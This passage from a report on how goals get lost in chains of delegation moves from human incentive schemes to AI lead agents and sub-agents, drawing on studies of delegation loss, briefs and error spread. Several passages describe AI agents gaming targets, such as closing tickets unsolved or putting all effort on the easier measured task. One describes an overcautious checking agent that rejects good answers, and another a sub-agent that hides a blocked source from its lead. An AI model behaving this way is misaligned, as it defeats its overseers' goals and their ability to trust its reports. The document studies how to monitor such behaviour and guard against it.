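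Outsiders can reduce this burden by doing some of the monitoring. China requires its cities to publish information about pollution, such as which firms broke emission limits, but many cities publish only part of it. Anderson and colleagues scored 50 cities on how well they complied. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese environmental group, then published the scores of 25 cities chosen at random. A city could earn 60 of the 100 points by following the rules to the letter. The other 40 were for making the information easy to find and use, which left less room for purely formal compliance.

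After a year, the average score had risen from 39.9 to 48.8 in the cities with published ratings and from 39.8 to 41.5 in the others. The difference was still 6.9 points after two years, though that estimate was less precise. Scoring a city took about one person-week. Anderson and colleagues chose cities that seemed likely to respond, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. They found little sign of a public reaction and think the ratings worked mainly because higher levels of government could now see who wasn't complying.

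Publishing information is only a proxy for clean air, and a city could publish everything without changing anything else. Liu, Buntaine and colleagues (2025) therefore followed the same cities for several more years in *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*. Local governments in the rated cities carried out about 90 percent more inspections than those in the other cities, and high-polluting firms broke emission limits on 37 percent fewer days. Air pollution was 8 to 10 percent lower. The air readings come from official stations, which some cities have influenced, but that would explain the lower pollution only if the rated cities influenced their stations more than the others did.

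Outside ratings suit a hop where one superior oversees many units that report on themselves. They also require a superior who can punish or reward those units. If the owner of the software company doesn't care about unsolved problems, a customer association's ranking of support desks will change little unless customers act on it.

### Secret weights and paired measures

Gaming is harder when people don't know exactly what will count. Bevan and Hood suggest that officials keep some details of an assessment secret until afterwards, so that the people being assessed are like drivers who know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are working.

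*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. If the employer announces what each task pays, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. If the worker has to guess which task will pay more, a cautious worker will put some effort into both.

Say a support worker has ten extra hours a month to divide between quick replies and diagnosis, and a coin toss at the end of the month decides which task earns $20 an hour. Spending five hours on each earns $100 for certain, while spending all ten on quick replies earns either $200 or nothing. Both average $100, so a worker who dislikes risk will split the hours even if quick replies are slightly easier, but one who doesn't mind risk will still choose the easier task.

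If the weight given to each task is secret, workers who favor one task bear some risk and will want higher pay for it. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which secrecy is still better than openness, but their result is theoretical. In a chain, secrecy also affects intermediaries, since a manager who doesn't know how the director weighs speed against quality can't set sensible targets for the workers. Secrecy is therefore safer at the last link in the chain than higher up.

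An open alternative is to pair a measure with another that gets worse when people game the first. Andrew Grove recommended this in *High Output Management* (1983). The support desk manager could pair closing times with the share of customers who report the same fault again within two weeks. This share must include repeat reports filed as new tickets, or workers will ask customers to open a new ticket instead of reopening the old one. In the NHS, a measure of delayed follow-up visits would have exposed how the hospital was meeting its target for new eye appointments.

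The second measure also needs enough weight. Suppose a worker earns $2 for each closed ticket and loses a fixed amount if the customer reports the fault again. If only half of the customers with unsolved problems do so, the deduction has to exceed $4, or closing unsolved tickets will still pay. Both measures also miss some forms of gaming. For example, a worker who passes every difficult customer to another team will close tickets quickly and have few repeat complaints.

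### When a good year raises the next target

People can also game a target by keeping it low. Soviet planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's result, so a factory that did well faced a harder target the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this an almost universal feature of economic planning. Managers responded by holding back output. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove, who wrote that a wise director fulfils the plan by "105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

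The *ratchet effect* can cancel a bonus. Suppose a team earns $10 for every solved problem above its target, and each year the target moves halfway toward the latest result. Solving one more problem earns $10 now, but raises the target by half a problem next year, a quarter the year after, and so on. The higher targets reduce later bonuses by $5, then $2.50, then $1.25, eventually adding up to $10. The team therefore gains only if it values later bonuses less than this year's.

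In 1971, the Soviet government introduced a bonus scheme that gave managers a reason to reveal what their factories could produce. As Weitzman describes it in *The new Soviet incentive model*, planners propose a target and a bonus for meeting it, and the factory may then choose a different target. Each unit the factory adds to the target raises the bonus by β. Each unit it produces beyond its chosen target adds a smaller amount, α, and each unit it falls short subtracts a larger amount, γ.

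Suppose the director proposes 1,000 solved problems a month and a bonus of $5,000, with α = $7, β = $10 and γ = $13. The team knows it can solve 1,200, and it earns the most by promising that number. If it accepts the proposed target, it earns $5,000 + 200 × $7 = $6,400. If it promises 1,200, it earns $5,000 + 200 × $10 = $7,000. If it promises 1,400, it earns $5,000 + 400 × $10 − 200 × $13 = $6,400.

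If the team is unsure how many problems it can solve, it does best to choose a target that it will meet with probability

(γ − β)/(γ − α).

Here that is one half. If missed targets seriously harm the company, the director can raise γ to $22, and the team will choose a target it expects to meet 80 percent of the time. This assumes the team cares only about its average bonus. A cautious team will choose a lower target.

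This scheme is most useful in the middle of a chain, where each level has to promise something to the level above before it knows what the level below can deliver. But it doesn't improve the measure. If the bonus is for closed tickets, a team that closes tickets without solving the problems will still truthfully promise a high number.

Weitzman acknowledged that the scheme eases the ratchet effect but doesn't remove it, because planners can still use good results to set the next plan. The terms were supposed to stay fixed for five years, which postponed the problem. In the reforms of the late 1980s, the government again tried to end the ratchet with five-year plan periods, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, this failed and bonuses still depended mainly on annual targets.

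The ratchet effect may be weaker where people can change employers. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed a strong effect in an experiment without labour market competition, but it nearly disappeared once they introduced competition. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) used nine annual surveys to look for it among senior managers. After a good year, the managers tended to find their next target easier, whereas the ratchet effect would make it harder.

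In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen proposed a simpler remedy of making pay independent of the budget target. If a manager's pay rises with performance at a constant rate, the manager has no reason to rush to reach a threshold or seek an easy target. This also avoids a dilemma that Bevan and Hood describe. A uniform target encourages everyone to perform just well enough to meet it, while targets based on each unit's past results bring back the ratchet effect.

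The main objection to a constant rate, which Weitzman had already given, is that people who depend on the output need to know in advance roughly how much there will be, so somebody has to set a target. The company's developers, for instance, need a forecast of how many faults the support desk will send them. Weitzman's scheme therefore suits work that others have to plan around, and a constant rate is suitable when only the total matters.

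### Judgment, direct contact and fewer levels

A superior who knows the work can also take into account what nobody measures, for example by giving a smaller bonus to a worker who closes tickets without solving the problems. But a court can't enforce a promise to reward work that the superior judges to be good, so workers have to trust the company to keep it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed that a good objective measure can undermine this trust, because a company that could do nearly as well by basing bonuses on that measure alone loses little by breaking its promise.

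Judgment works best when it comes from the immediate superior, who can see the work, but it works only if that superior doesn't share the subordinate's target. Soviet supervisors had a stake in the same figures as the factories they supervised, and Bevan and Hood report that the supervisors tolerated or even encouraged gaming. The support desk's team leaders have the same conflict of interest.

The director can bypass the managers in between by talking to the workers directly. Bevan and Hood cite a study of nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always got a useful tip from staff. They also suggest that a visit might have revealed the high death rate in a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where staff were distressed by what was happening. Catchball also carries such warnings up the chain, but they must pass through the managers, who may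 want to suppress them.

The main drawback of a superior meeting with workers two levels down is the time it takes. A director with five managers, each with eight workers, would need 40 hours a year to meet every worker twice for half an hour. The director should ask what prevents people from solving problems but avoid giving orders, because orders from the director would leave the workers with two bosses. Workers also need protection from a manager who resents what they say.

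Removing a level permanently shortens the chain but leaves the level above with more direct reports. It helps most when the removed level caused much of the loss. The audit of 200 tickets traced the main fault to the manager's one-day limit, so removing the director would have left that limit in place.

### Who checks the checkers

Most of these remedies add another measure or another agent, which could also fail. Gujarat's auditors needed engineering colleges to check their work, and the colleges might need checking too. More monitors don't necessarily help, either. Bevan and Hood cite a count of nearly 20 health regulators and assessors in addition to the main ones, yet none of them systematically audited the data behind the star ratings.

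Layers of checking can be added without the total work growing without limit. If each layer repeats 20 percent of the checks made by the layer before, the second layer does a fifth as much work as the first, and the third does a twenty-fifth. However many layers there are, the later ones together add no more than a quarter to the work of the first.

A checker with no stake in the result also needs less checking. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they couldn't lose business from the plants whose readings they retook.

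The principal can also test a monitor with a question whose answer the principal already knows. Duflo and colleagues cite a proposal by the economist David Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The owner of the software company could plant faults in test accounts and open a few tickets about them under invented customer names. If a worker closes one of these tickets without fixing the fault, the auditor should report it. The owner can check this directly, so the test needs no further monitor.

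None of these methods helps if everyone honestly reports the wrong thing. Gujarat's auditors measured emissions on days that the plants knew in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit. Someone still has to compare the measures with the goal from time to time. The two pollution experiments are persuasive because the researchers made this comparison. Besides better reports, they found lower emissions in Gujarat and cleaner air in China.

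### Which remedy for which failure

A remedy should match the failure at a particular hop, because most of them do little about the others.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | Independent auditors and random rechecks | Higher fees (nearly double in Gujarat) | Cheaper, since testers can repeat the task |
| Many units ignore a rule | Published ratings by an outsider | About a person-week per city in China | Puts pressure on suppliers, not on agents |
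| Neglect of one task for another | Paired measures or secret weights | More measurement, or higher pay for risk | Pairs can work; secret weights probably won't |
| Low promises and holding back | Self-chosen targets on terms fixed for years | Mistakes in the terms last longer | Seldom necessary |
| Rushing to meet a threshold | A constant rate of pay | Others can't plan around a target | Works as a graded score |
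| Intermediaries hide bad news | Contact two levels down, or fewer levels | Superiors' time | Cheap, since anyone can read the lowest agent's work |
| Harm that no measure covers | A superior's judgment | Favouritism and broken promises | Needs a judge with different blind spots |

AI agents differ from people most in how easily their work can be checked. In Gujarat, engineers usually returned to a chimney days after the auditor, when the emissions might have changed. A company can log everything an AI agent does and run it again from the same starting point. It could give the agent the same 200 tickets with and without the one-day limit and compare how many problems it solves. A similar test with people would take weeks and two separate groups of tickets. Planting faults also takes almost no effort. The log shows what the agent did but not always why, so reviewers should rely more on its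 actions than on its explanations.

Choosing an auditor at random doesn't make it independent if every candidate runs on the same model as the agent it audits. A different model, or a person who checks a sample, comes closer to the role of the engineering colleges.

Secret weights rely on a dislike of risk, which an AI agent may not have. If training rewards the agent for its average score, it has no reason to hedge against a coin toss and will put all ten hours into quick replies. The developer can get balanced effort without secret weights by scoring the agent on the lower of its two results, since ten hours of quick replies and no diagnosis would then score zero.

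An agent that remembers nothing between tasks also has no reason to hold back to get an easier target later. But an outside supplier that runs the agent and renegotiates its targets every year does have that reason, so the company should fix the terms for several years.

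## Writing briefs for AI sub-agents and measuring what gets lost

When one AI agent delegates a task to another, the *lead agent* writes a brief, and the *sub-agent* starts work knowing little else about the task. The sub-agent searches, reads or writes code on its own, sometimes for dozens of steps, and returns a short report. The lead agent usually sees only that report, so information can get lost in both the brief and the report.

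This arrangement exists because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and often does worse as the window fills. A sub-agent can read many web pages and return a few paragraphs, which leaves the lead agent room to plan. But a sub-agent typically has only the brief to go on, unlike a new worker at the support desk, who can ask a colleague what an instruction means.

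### Whether to delegate at all

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation helps with simple fact-finding. Each question required several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four countries. The study compared a single agent that searched the web itself with a lead agent that had no web access and gave the searches to sub-agents running the same model. The table shows average accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen3 model, all released in 2025.

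| Arrangement | Facts from before the models' training ended | More recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Lead agent may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Lead agent must delegate | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation made little difference when the lead agent might already know the answer, but lowered scores by about ten points when it couldn't. The effect varied widely between models. On questions about recent growth rates, GPT-5's score fell from 89 percent to 35 percent when it had to delegate, while the Qwen model gained as much as 25 points on questions about recent product launches.

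Sub-agents can contribute more when the work is more complex. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in *MS-Eval* on 166 office tasks, 89 of which they had marked as suited to sub-agents. GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents on 94 percent of the tasks they had not marked, while MiniMax-M3 failed to use them on 80 percent of the suitable ones. Sub-agents raised the cost for nearly every model. With sub-agents, Qwen3.8-Max solved 10 percentage points more tasks for an extra dollar per task, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 cost more and solved fewer.

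The marks are only the researchers' judgment. When they gave one model the ideal delegation plan for each task, it needed fewer steps but solved about as many tasks as a single agent and cost roughly three times as much. In nearly half of the cases where having sub-agents available improved the result, the lead agent hadn't used any.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends sub-agents when a single agent performs measurably worse as its context fills, when several tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It warns against giving every team or type of problem its own agent, because the system then copies the organization chart. If the software company built director, manager and worker agents, it would recreate the chain that failed. A single agent that opens a billing or diagnosis guide when it needs one would avoid two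 of the hops.

### What the brief should contain

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SearchSwarm* that sub-agents given a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or investigate what the lead agent already knows. Their lead agent therefore has to write as if to a new colleague, explaining why the task matters, what it has established, what remains uncertain, which leads it has ruled out and what result it needs back.

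For the lost invoices, a thin brief might read "Fix the missing invoices." A fuller one could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The customer must be able to send last month's invoices. A lasting repair matters more than a quick reply. |
| Task | Find out why invoices disappear after the customer saves them. |
| Constraints | Work on a copy of the customer's data. |
| Known facts | The trouble began after Monday's update. Reinstalling the program didn't help. |
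| Guesses | Two people saving at once might cause it, but nobody has checked. |
| Test of success | The steps that used to lose an invoice no longer do, and the missing invoices are back. |

The test of success needs the most care because the sub-agent will treat it as its target. If the test is "the ticket is closed", the sub-agent can pass it by sending the help-page link.

Some evidence suggests that fuller briefs help. On 200 difficult web-search questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 percent without sub-agents, 50.0 with a delegation tool and almost no guidance, and 57.7 with the full instructions that Lan and colleagues wrote. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the first gain could easily be due to chance. The full instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more and required sub-agents to cite sources, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the briefs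 contributed.

Adding detail can also do harm if the detail is wrong. When GPT-5 was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it told its sub-agent to look up a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. Stojanovska and colleagues found that when GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books but only 6 percent for recent ones. When it worked alone, it was right in 63 percent of the searches for recent books where it added this detail.

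Banning such additions would also remove the useful ones. In another case, the lead agent correctly named a book's author, which helped the sub-agent find the right book. It is safer to include the original request word for word and label everything else as a fact or a guess.

### What repeated retelling removes

In a longer chain, each agent may summarize a brief that is already a summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. Across 100 such chains, an average of 34 percent of the article's 26 facts remained.

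Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at about 50 words. If the facts had kept disappearing at the initial rate, less than 1 percent would have survived. A constant rate of loss per step therefore describes these chains poorly, probably because a very short text leaves little for the next agent to cut.

The city's name always survived, but hedged statements and people's claims typically disappeared after a single step. In an instruction like "close tickets within a day where possible," the words "where possible" would be lost first. A second experiment started with ten texts that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed nearly the same moderate confidence. A lead agent at the end of such a chain couldn't tell a careful guess from a verified diagnosis.

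The task in this study was to give the important parts, so some loss was expected, but a translation should keep everything. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One text began with a lorry driver being fined after a load of slabs wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

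With one of the models, accuracy on news articles fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and less randomness in the choice of words reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. The models were small and are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Invented facts are still worth checking for, because a reader will notice them less easily than missing ones.

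### Sixty-five handovers with the full history

Agents can avoid much of this loss by passing on the original text. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAZ, a system in which an agent works by writing code and can access its instructions and whole history as stored data. When the agent's context window is nearly full, it starts a new agent and passes on this data with a summary and a list of next steps. The new agent can search the history without having to read all of it.

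JAZ was tested with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on a simulated year of college with 1,284 tasks. For 207 of the tasks, an agent needed information from more than 50 tasks earlier. JAZ solved 73 percent of these. A nearly identical system, whose agents had to write out any information they passed on, solved 39 percent. A specialized memory system solved 62 to 67 percent at three to six times the cost of JAZ.

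One exam question depended on a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. In a typical run, the JAZ agents had made 65 handovers by the time they reached the question, each time passing on the full history. The current agent searched that history, found the relevant lectures and answered correctly. JAZ got this question right in five of six runs, and the comparison system got it wrong in all twelve of its runs.

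The comparison system failed because its agents copied out their instructions themselves. The prompt told them to copy it word for word, but after several handovers they had lost or garbled the instructions to keep a history and to search it for exam questions. In nearly every run, the agents eventually stopped keeping a history.

A company can apply the same idea by storing the owner's original request in a file that every agent can access. An intermediary needs this kind of information about the goal, from outside the chain, to correct an error it inherited. But a support desk's full history contains private customer data and abandoned guesses, so sub-agents should get access only to the parts they may need.

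The 65 handovers were also easier than a hierarchy of targets, because each agent took over all the remaining work under the same instructions and none had to turn the goal into a narrower measure for the next. The experiment shows that a long chain can preserve information, but it didn't test whether agents would still pursue the original goal after it had been turned into a series of new targets.

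### What the report should include

A sub-agent's failures can be as useful to the lead agent as its answers. In one case that Stojanovska and colleagues describe, the lead agent told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, but the site blocked it. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that hit the same block. When a website refused access, single agents answered 73 percent of the affected items correctly, but lead agents that had to delegate answered 54 percent correctly.

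Telling sub-agents to report such failures helped only sometimes. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 improved from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the 89 percent it reached alone, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 73 to 64 percent. Each result comes from only 30 questions, so both changes could be due to chance. Knowing that a source is blocked also helps little if the agent doesn't then choose a better one.

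The report should also cite a source for every important claim so that the lead agent can check it. The lead agent in Lan and colleagues' trained model appears to do this. On one benchmark, 26 percent of its actions were page visits and 11 percent were new searches. A lead agent that has no evidence to check may ask again. In Stojanovska and colleagues' study, lead agents sent out the same task again after 6 to 9 percent of correct answers.

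A lead agent with several good reports still has to combine them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as lead agents on 400 tasks. An AI grader scored how well they split the work, delegated it and combined the results, and combining received the lowest scores. Asking every sub-agent for the same fields (answer, sources, failed attempts and open questions) should make gaps and contradictions easier to spot.

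### When the sub-agent is weaker than the lead

Many systems use cheaper models for sub-agents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this with two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, on 180 questions about files that included unreliable information. The table shows how often each arrangement led to a particular wrong answer.

| Who read the files | Claude Code | Codex |
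|---|---|---|
| Lead agent alone | 1 | 0 |
| Equally strong sub-agent | 0 | 1 |
| Weaker sub-agent | 20 | 44 |
| Weaker model alone | 22 | 58 |

When all the files were reliable, delegation caused no such errors in either tool. The error rate depended mainly on the model that read the files, even though a stronger model gave the final answer.

Yet Stojanovska and colleagues found that delegation hurt even when both agents used the same model. The results may differ because of how much the lead agent had to guess when it wrote the brief. In Wang and Mannby's study, it had little to guess because the answers were in the files, but in the web-search study it could easily guess wrong about recent books. An equally strong sub-agent may therefore read the evidence well and still answer the wrong question. Cheaper sub-agents are safest for work that the lead agent can easily check, such as finding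 a passage for the lead agent to read.

### How far an unnoticed error spreads

Later steps build on earlier results, including wrong ones. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with three to seven steps, each of which used the previous result. They planted a fault near the start and counted how many later steps were wrong. The average rose from 0.93 in three-step problems to 4.67 in seven-step ones. These averages exclude faults that broke tools, which did no lasting damage because the model did the calculation without them.

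Most of this increase follows from the design, because the fault could spoil only one later step in a three-step problem but five in a seven-step problem. In both cases, about 93 percent of the steps it could reach were wrong, so the error neither faded nor grew, and the carry-over factor was close to 1. This is expected in arithmetic, where a wrong input nearly always gives a wrong output. A single agent performed all the steps, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when separate agents brief one another.

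The kind of fault mattered more. When an instruction was ambiguous, the model inferred the intended meaning in 30 percent of cases, or 40 percent when the researchers presented the same calculation as a loan application. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results or a premature action. Retrying didn't help because the fault remained.

In a further test, the model had permission to correct what it had been given. It recovered from 67 percent of the hidden faults when it also had a trusted copy of the earlier result, but from only 8 percent without one. An instruction to watch for mistakes may therefore achieve little by itself, so the support-desk agent that writes to the customer should be able to check the diagnosis against the original complaint.

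### Lost information or a bad target

Nearly all these studies measure lost or distorted information. The sub-agent that looked up the wrong song wasn't gaming a target, and a better brief would have prevented its mistake. But it wouldn't stop a worker who already knows what the customer needs from closing the invoice ticket unsolved to meet the one-day limit.

A company can test which problem it has by running the same 200 tickets four times, using a full brief and a shorter one, each with and without the one-day limit. The full brief includes the owner's goal and the customer's full complaint, and the shorter one doesn't. Suppose the agents solve 80 percent of the problems with the full brief and no limit, but 50 percent with the full brief and the limit. Missing information can't explain that drop, because the agents had the same information both times. If the full brief instead raises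 the result from 50 to 80 percent with or without the limit, the company should improve its briefs first.

### Beyond two levels

Several of these experiments involve long chains, but what passes along them differs from the targets at the support desk.

| Experiment | Length | What passes along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Stojanovska and colleagues, Lan and colleagues | Two levels | Separate search tasks |
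| Ding and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | Two levels | Parts of a larger task |
| Chen and colleagues | Three to seven steps | Numbers, with one agent doing every step |
| Li and colleagues | 65 handovers in one run | All remaining work, with the full history |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara, Mohamed and colleagues | 100 steps | A text to retell or translate |

None of them follows a chain of three or more AI agents, each setting a new measurable target for the next, and compares the final result with the original goal. The loss of roughly 45 percent per added level that He measured in a tree of agents applies to findings passed up the tree. The teams that proved Fermat's Last Theorem split their goal many times, but a computer checked every split. These results therefore don't supply a better figure for chains of targets than the 3 percent loss per hop assumed in the earlier calculation.

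A company that runs a deeper chain can measure part of the loss on its own. It could put ten checkable details in the first brief, including the purpose, an exception, a limit and a guess labelled as such, and look for them in the logged briefs at every level. If on average nine survive the first hop, eight the second and three the third, the company should examine the third hop. It should also give some of the same tasks to a single agent with the full original request, because it can't otherwise tell whether the chain is worth having.

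## Letting an intermediary correct its target by the original goal

Some targets in a long chain will be wrong even if every brief is complete. An intermediary that notices a bad target can pass it down anyway, or it can re-anchor by adjusting the target to fit the original goal. Re-anchoring requires independent information about the goal, permission to change the target, and enough judgment to tell a bad target from a good one whose reasons the intermediary doesn't know.

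### Orders that state their purpose

Armies have long done this through *mission command*, which developed from Prussian practice in the nineteenth century. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave most of the method to them. US Army orders state the unit's task and the intent of the commanders one and two levels above the headquarters that issues them. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a hill so that the battalion can cross the bridge below. If the battalion crosses upstream instead, a captain who knows only the task will stay on the hill, but one who knows the purpose can move to protect the new crossing.

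At the support desk, the manager would tell the workers to close tickets within a day and explain that customers dislike waiting. The manager would add that the director wants customers to stay and the owner wants their problems solved. A worker with the lost-invoice ticket could then see that sending a help-page link serves neither the director's purpose nor the owner's. The worker could pass the ticket to a developer and tell the customer when to expect a fix.

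A two-level rule doesn't carry the original goal to the bottom of a longer chain. Once the company adds team leaders, their instructions to the workers include the director's goal but not the owner's. AI agents can easily copy the owner's words to every level, so they have little reason to accept this limit. They should still keep the purposes in between, because the top-level goal is often too broad to settle a case. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. The models are supposed to follow a chain of command and use the broad goal only to resolve ambiguities.

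Stating the purpose isn't enough. US Army doctrine also counts competence, mutual trust and a willingness to accept risk among the principles of mission command. A support worker who loses a bonus for every late ticket will probably ignore the owner's goal, however clearly the instructions state it.

AI agents also need skill to use a stated goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the overall goal to a supervising agent that watches the others and steps in when they stop working toward it. In one typical failure, a checking agent kept rejecting good answers because its task was to let nothing doubtful through. In a system with five roles, an untrained supervisor made the results worse. After the researchers trained it on the outcomes of its interventions, it improved the results by 5.34 points.

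### Treating the target as evidence

If nobody has stated the purpose of a target, an intermediary can infer from the target what the person who set it probably wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this inference into a calculation. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a destination quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her instructions don't penalize lava, and a robot that follows them literally may drive through it.

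Their robot instead assumes that Alice chose instructions that work well in the places she had in mind. The probability that she would give a particular instruction is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is how well the resulting behaviour serves her true goal in those places, and β describes how good she is at choosing instructions. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which goals are probable, given what she said. A goal that ignores lava and one that forbids it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so her instruction is equally likely under both. It therefore gives the robot no reason to think that lava is safe.

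A support worker can reason in the same way about the one-day limit. Suppose the manager was thinking of routine requests such as password resets. For those, "close within a day" and "solve within a day" lead to the same work, so the worker can't tell from the limit which one the manager meant. A fault that takes three days to diagnose is outside the range of requests the manager had in mind, so the limit is only weak evidence of what the manager wants in that case.

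Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps where 5 percent of the squares were lava. In simple versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava. When two sensors whose readings had always matched began to conflict, it headed for a destination that both detected. Every method did much worse when software first sorted each square into grass, dirt or destination, because none of these categories covered lava. A manager who sees only ticket categories has the same problem if none of them covers lost data.

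### A manager told to cut call times

Suppose the company also offers support by phone, and the manager is told to cut call times. Before the order, the manager was 90 percent sure that the owner wanted problems solved and 10 percent sure that the owner wanted only lower costs. An owner who wants problems solved would give such an order 20 percent of the time, and one who wants only lower costs would give it 45 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the owner wants problems solved is now

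(0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.45) = 0.8.

The manager can shorten calls by having workers hang up on difficult customers, by giving workers better scripts, or by paying a specialist to take over hard calls. The values below are invented.

| Option | If the owner wants problems solved (80%) | If the owner wants only lower costs (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up on hard calls | −10 | +4 | −7.2 |
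| Better scripts | +3 | +2 | 2.8 |
| Specialist for hard calls | +8 | −3 | 5.8 |

Someone who looks only at call times may choose to hang up, since this shortens calls the most. But hanging up is better than using scripts only if the manager is more than about 87 percent sure that the owner cares only about cost, so a rough guess at the owner's goal is enough to reject hanging up.

The choice between the other two depends on the manager's attitude to risk. The specialist has the higher expected value, but the scripts are better in the worst case, where they gain 2 points and the specialist loses 3. The robot on the lava maps plans for the worst case, so it would choose the scripts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

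The method can only find goals that the intermediary has considered. If the owner plans to sell the company next year and the manager never thinks of this, the calculation will not reveal it. The method also assumes that principals make random mistakes, whereas every level of the support desk favored whatever was quickest to measure. A manager who knows about such a bias should correct for it.

### Keeping a record of current wishes

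An intermediary can also act on a goal that is out of date. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks such as coding and mathematics into conversations in which the user adds, changes and withdraws requirements. They tested eight models on the same 125 tasks. The models fully solved 58 to 64 percent of the tasks when given the final version in a single message, but only 18 to 26 percent in the conversations with the most changes.

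The researchers then tried several remedies with one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B, on conversations of medium difficulty. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Final task in one message | 0.778 |
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation, summarized as it went along | 0.354 |
| Conversation, compressed in two stages | 0.392 |
| Conversation and a record of current wishes | 0.467 |
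| Conversation and the exact final wishes | 0.549 |

The length of the conversation explains little of the loss. When the user stated the final task at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, the score was 0.734. Summaries didn't reliably help, possibly because they can keep an old requirement alongside the new one.

A second model keeps the record of current wishes as a list of requirements, which it updates after every message. It removes withdrawn requirements and any conclusions based on them. Suppose the owner asks the desk to put business customers first, and the manager changes the shifts to suit them. If the owner later withdraws the request, deleting it from the record isn't enough, because the shifts still favour business customers. Each entry in the desk's record should therefore show who asked for it, when, and what depends on it.

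The record raised the score by 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.17. But it had no clear advantage over ordinary recaps that used a similar amount of computing, so restating what the user currently wants may matter more than the format of the restatement. In a separate test with live tools, the model scored about 0.10 points lower when the user's wishes changed during the conversation, and this loss disappeared when the user restated the final wishes at the end. An intermediary could ask its principal for the same kind of restatement before starting work that takes a lot of resources.

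Even when given the exact final wishes, the model scored well below 0.778, so old requirements in the conversation may still have misled it. A sub-agent that receives only the current record, with the history stored elsewhere, might avoid this. The study involved one user and one agent, so it doesn't show how well a shared record works in a chain.

### Sending a doubtful target back up

The manager in the phone example could also ask the owner what they want. If the owner wants problems solved, the manager will hire the specialist and gain 8 points. If the owner wants only lower costs, the manager will have workers hang up and gain 4. The average is 7.2 points, compared with 5.8 without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the owner's time and any delay together subtract less than 1.4 points.

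Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that an AI agent should challenge a request or ask a human if the request is permitted but ambiguous in context. The paper borrows the term *zone of indifference* from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, this zone covers nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent down a long chain.

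Too many questions cause *alarm fatigue*, in which overseers approve requests without reading them. If workers query 2 percent of the desk's 40,000 tickets, the manager gets about three questions per working day. At 20 percent, the manager gets 32 and will probably start approving them unread. The proposal therefore has agents ask more often when stakes or uncertainty are high. If a failure can be undone, the agent may reassign the task, but if the failure is critical and irreversible, the agent must stop or call a human.

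The proposal also includes *liability firebreaks* for long chains. At set points, an agent either accepts full liability for everything that happens below it or stops and asks the human principal for new authority. At the support desk, a manager who wants to relax the one-day limit could take responsibility for the results or get the owner's approval.

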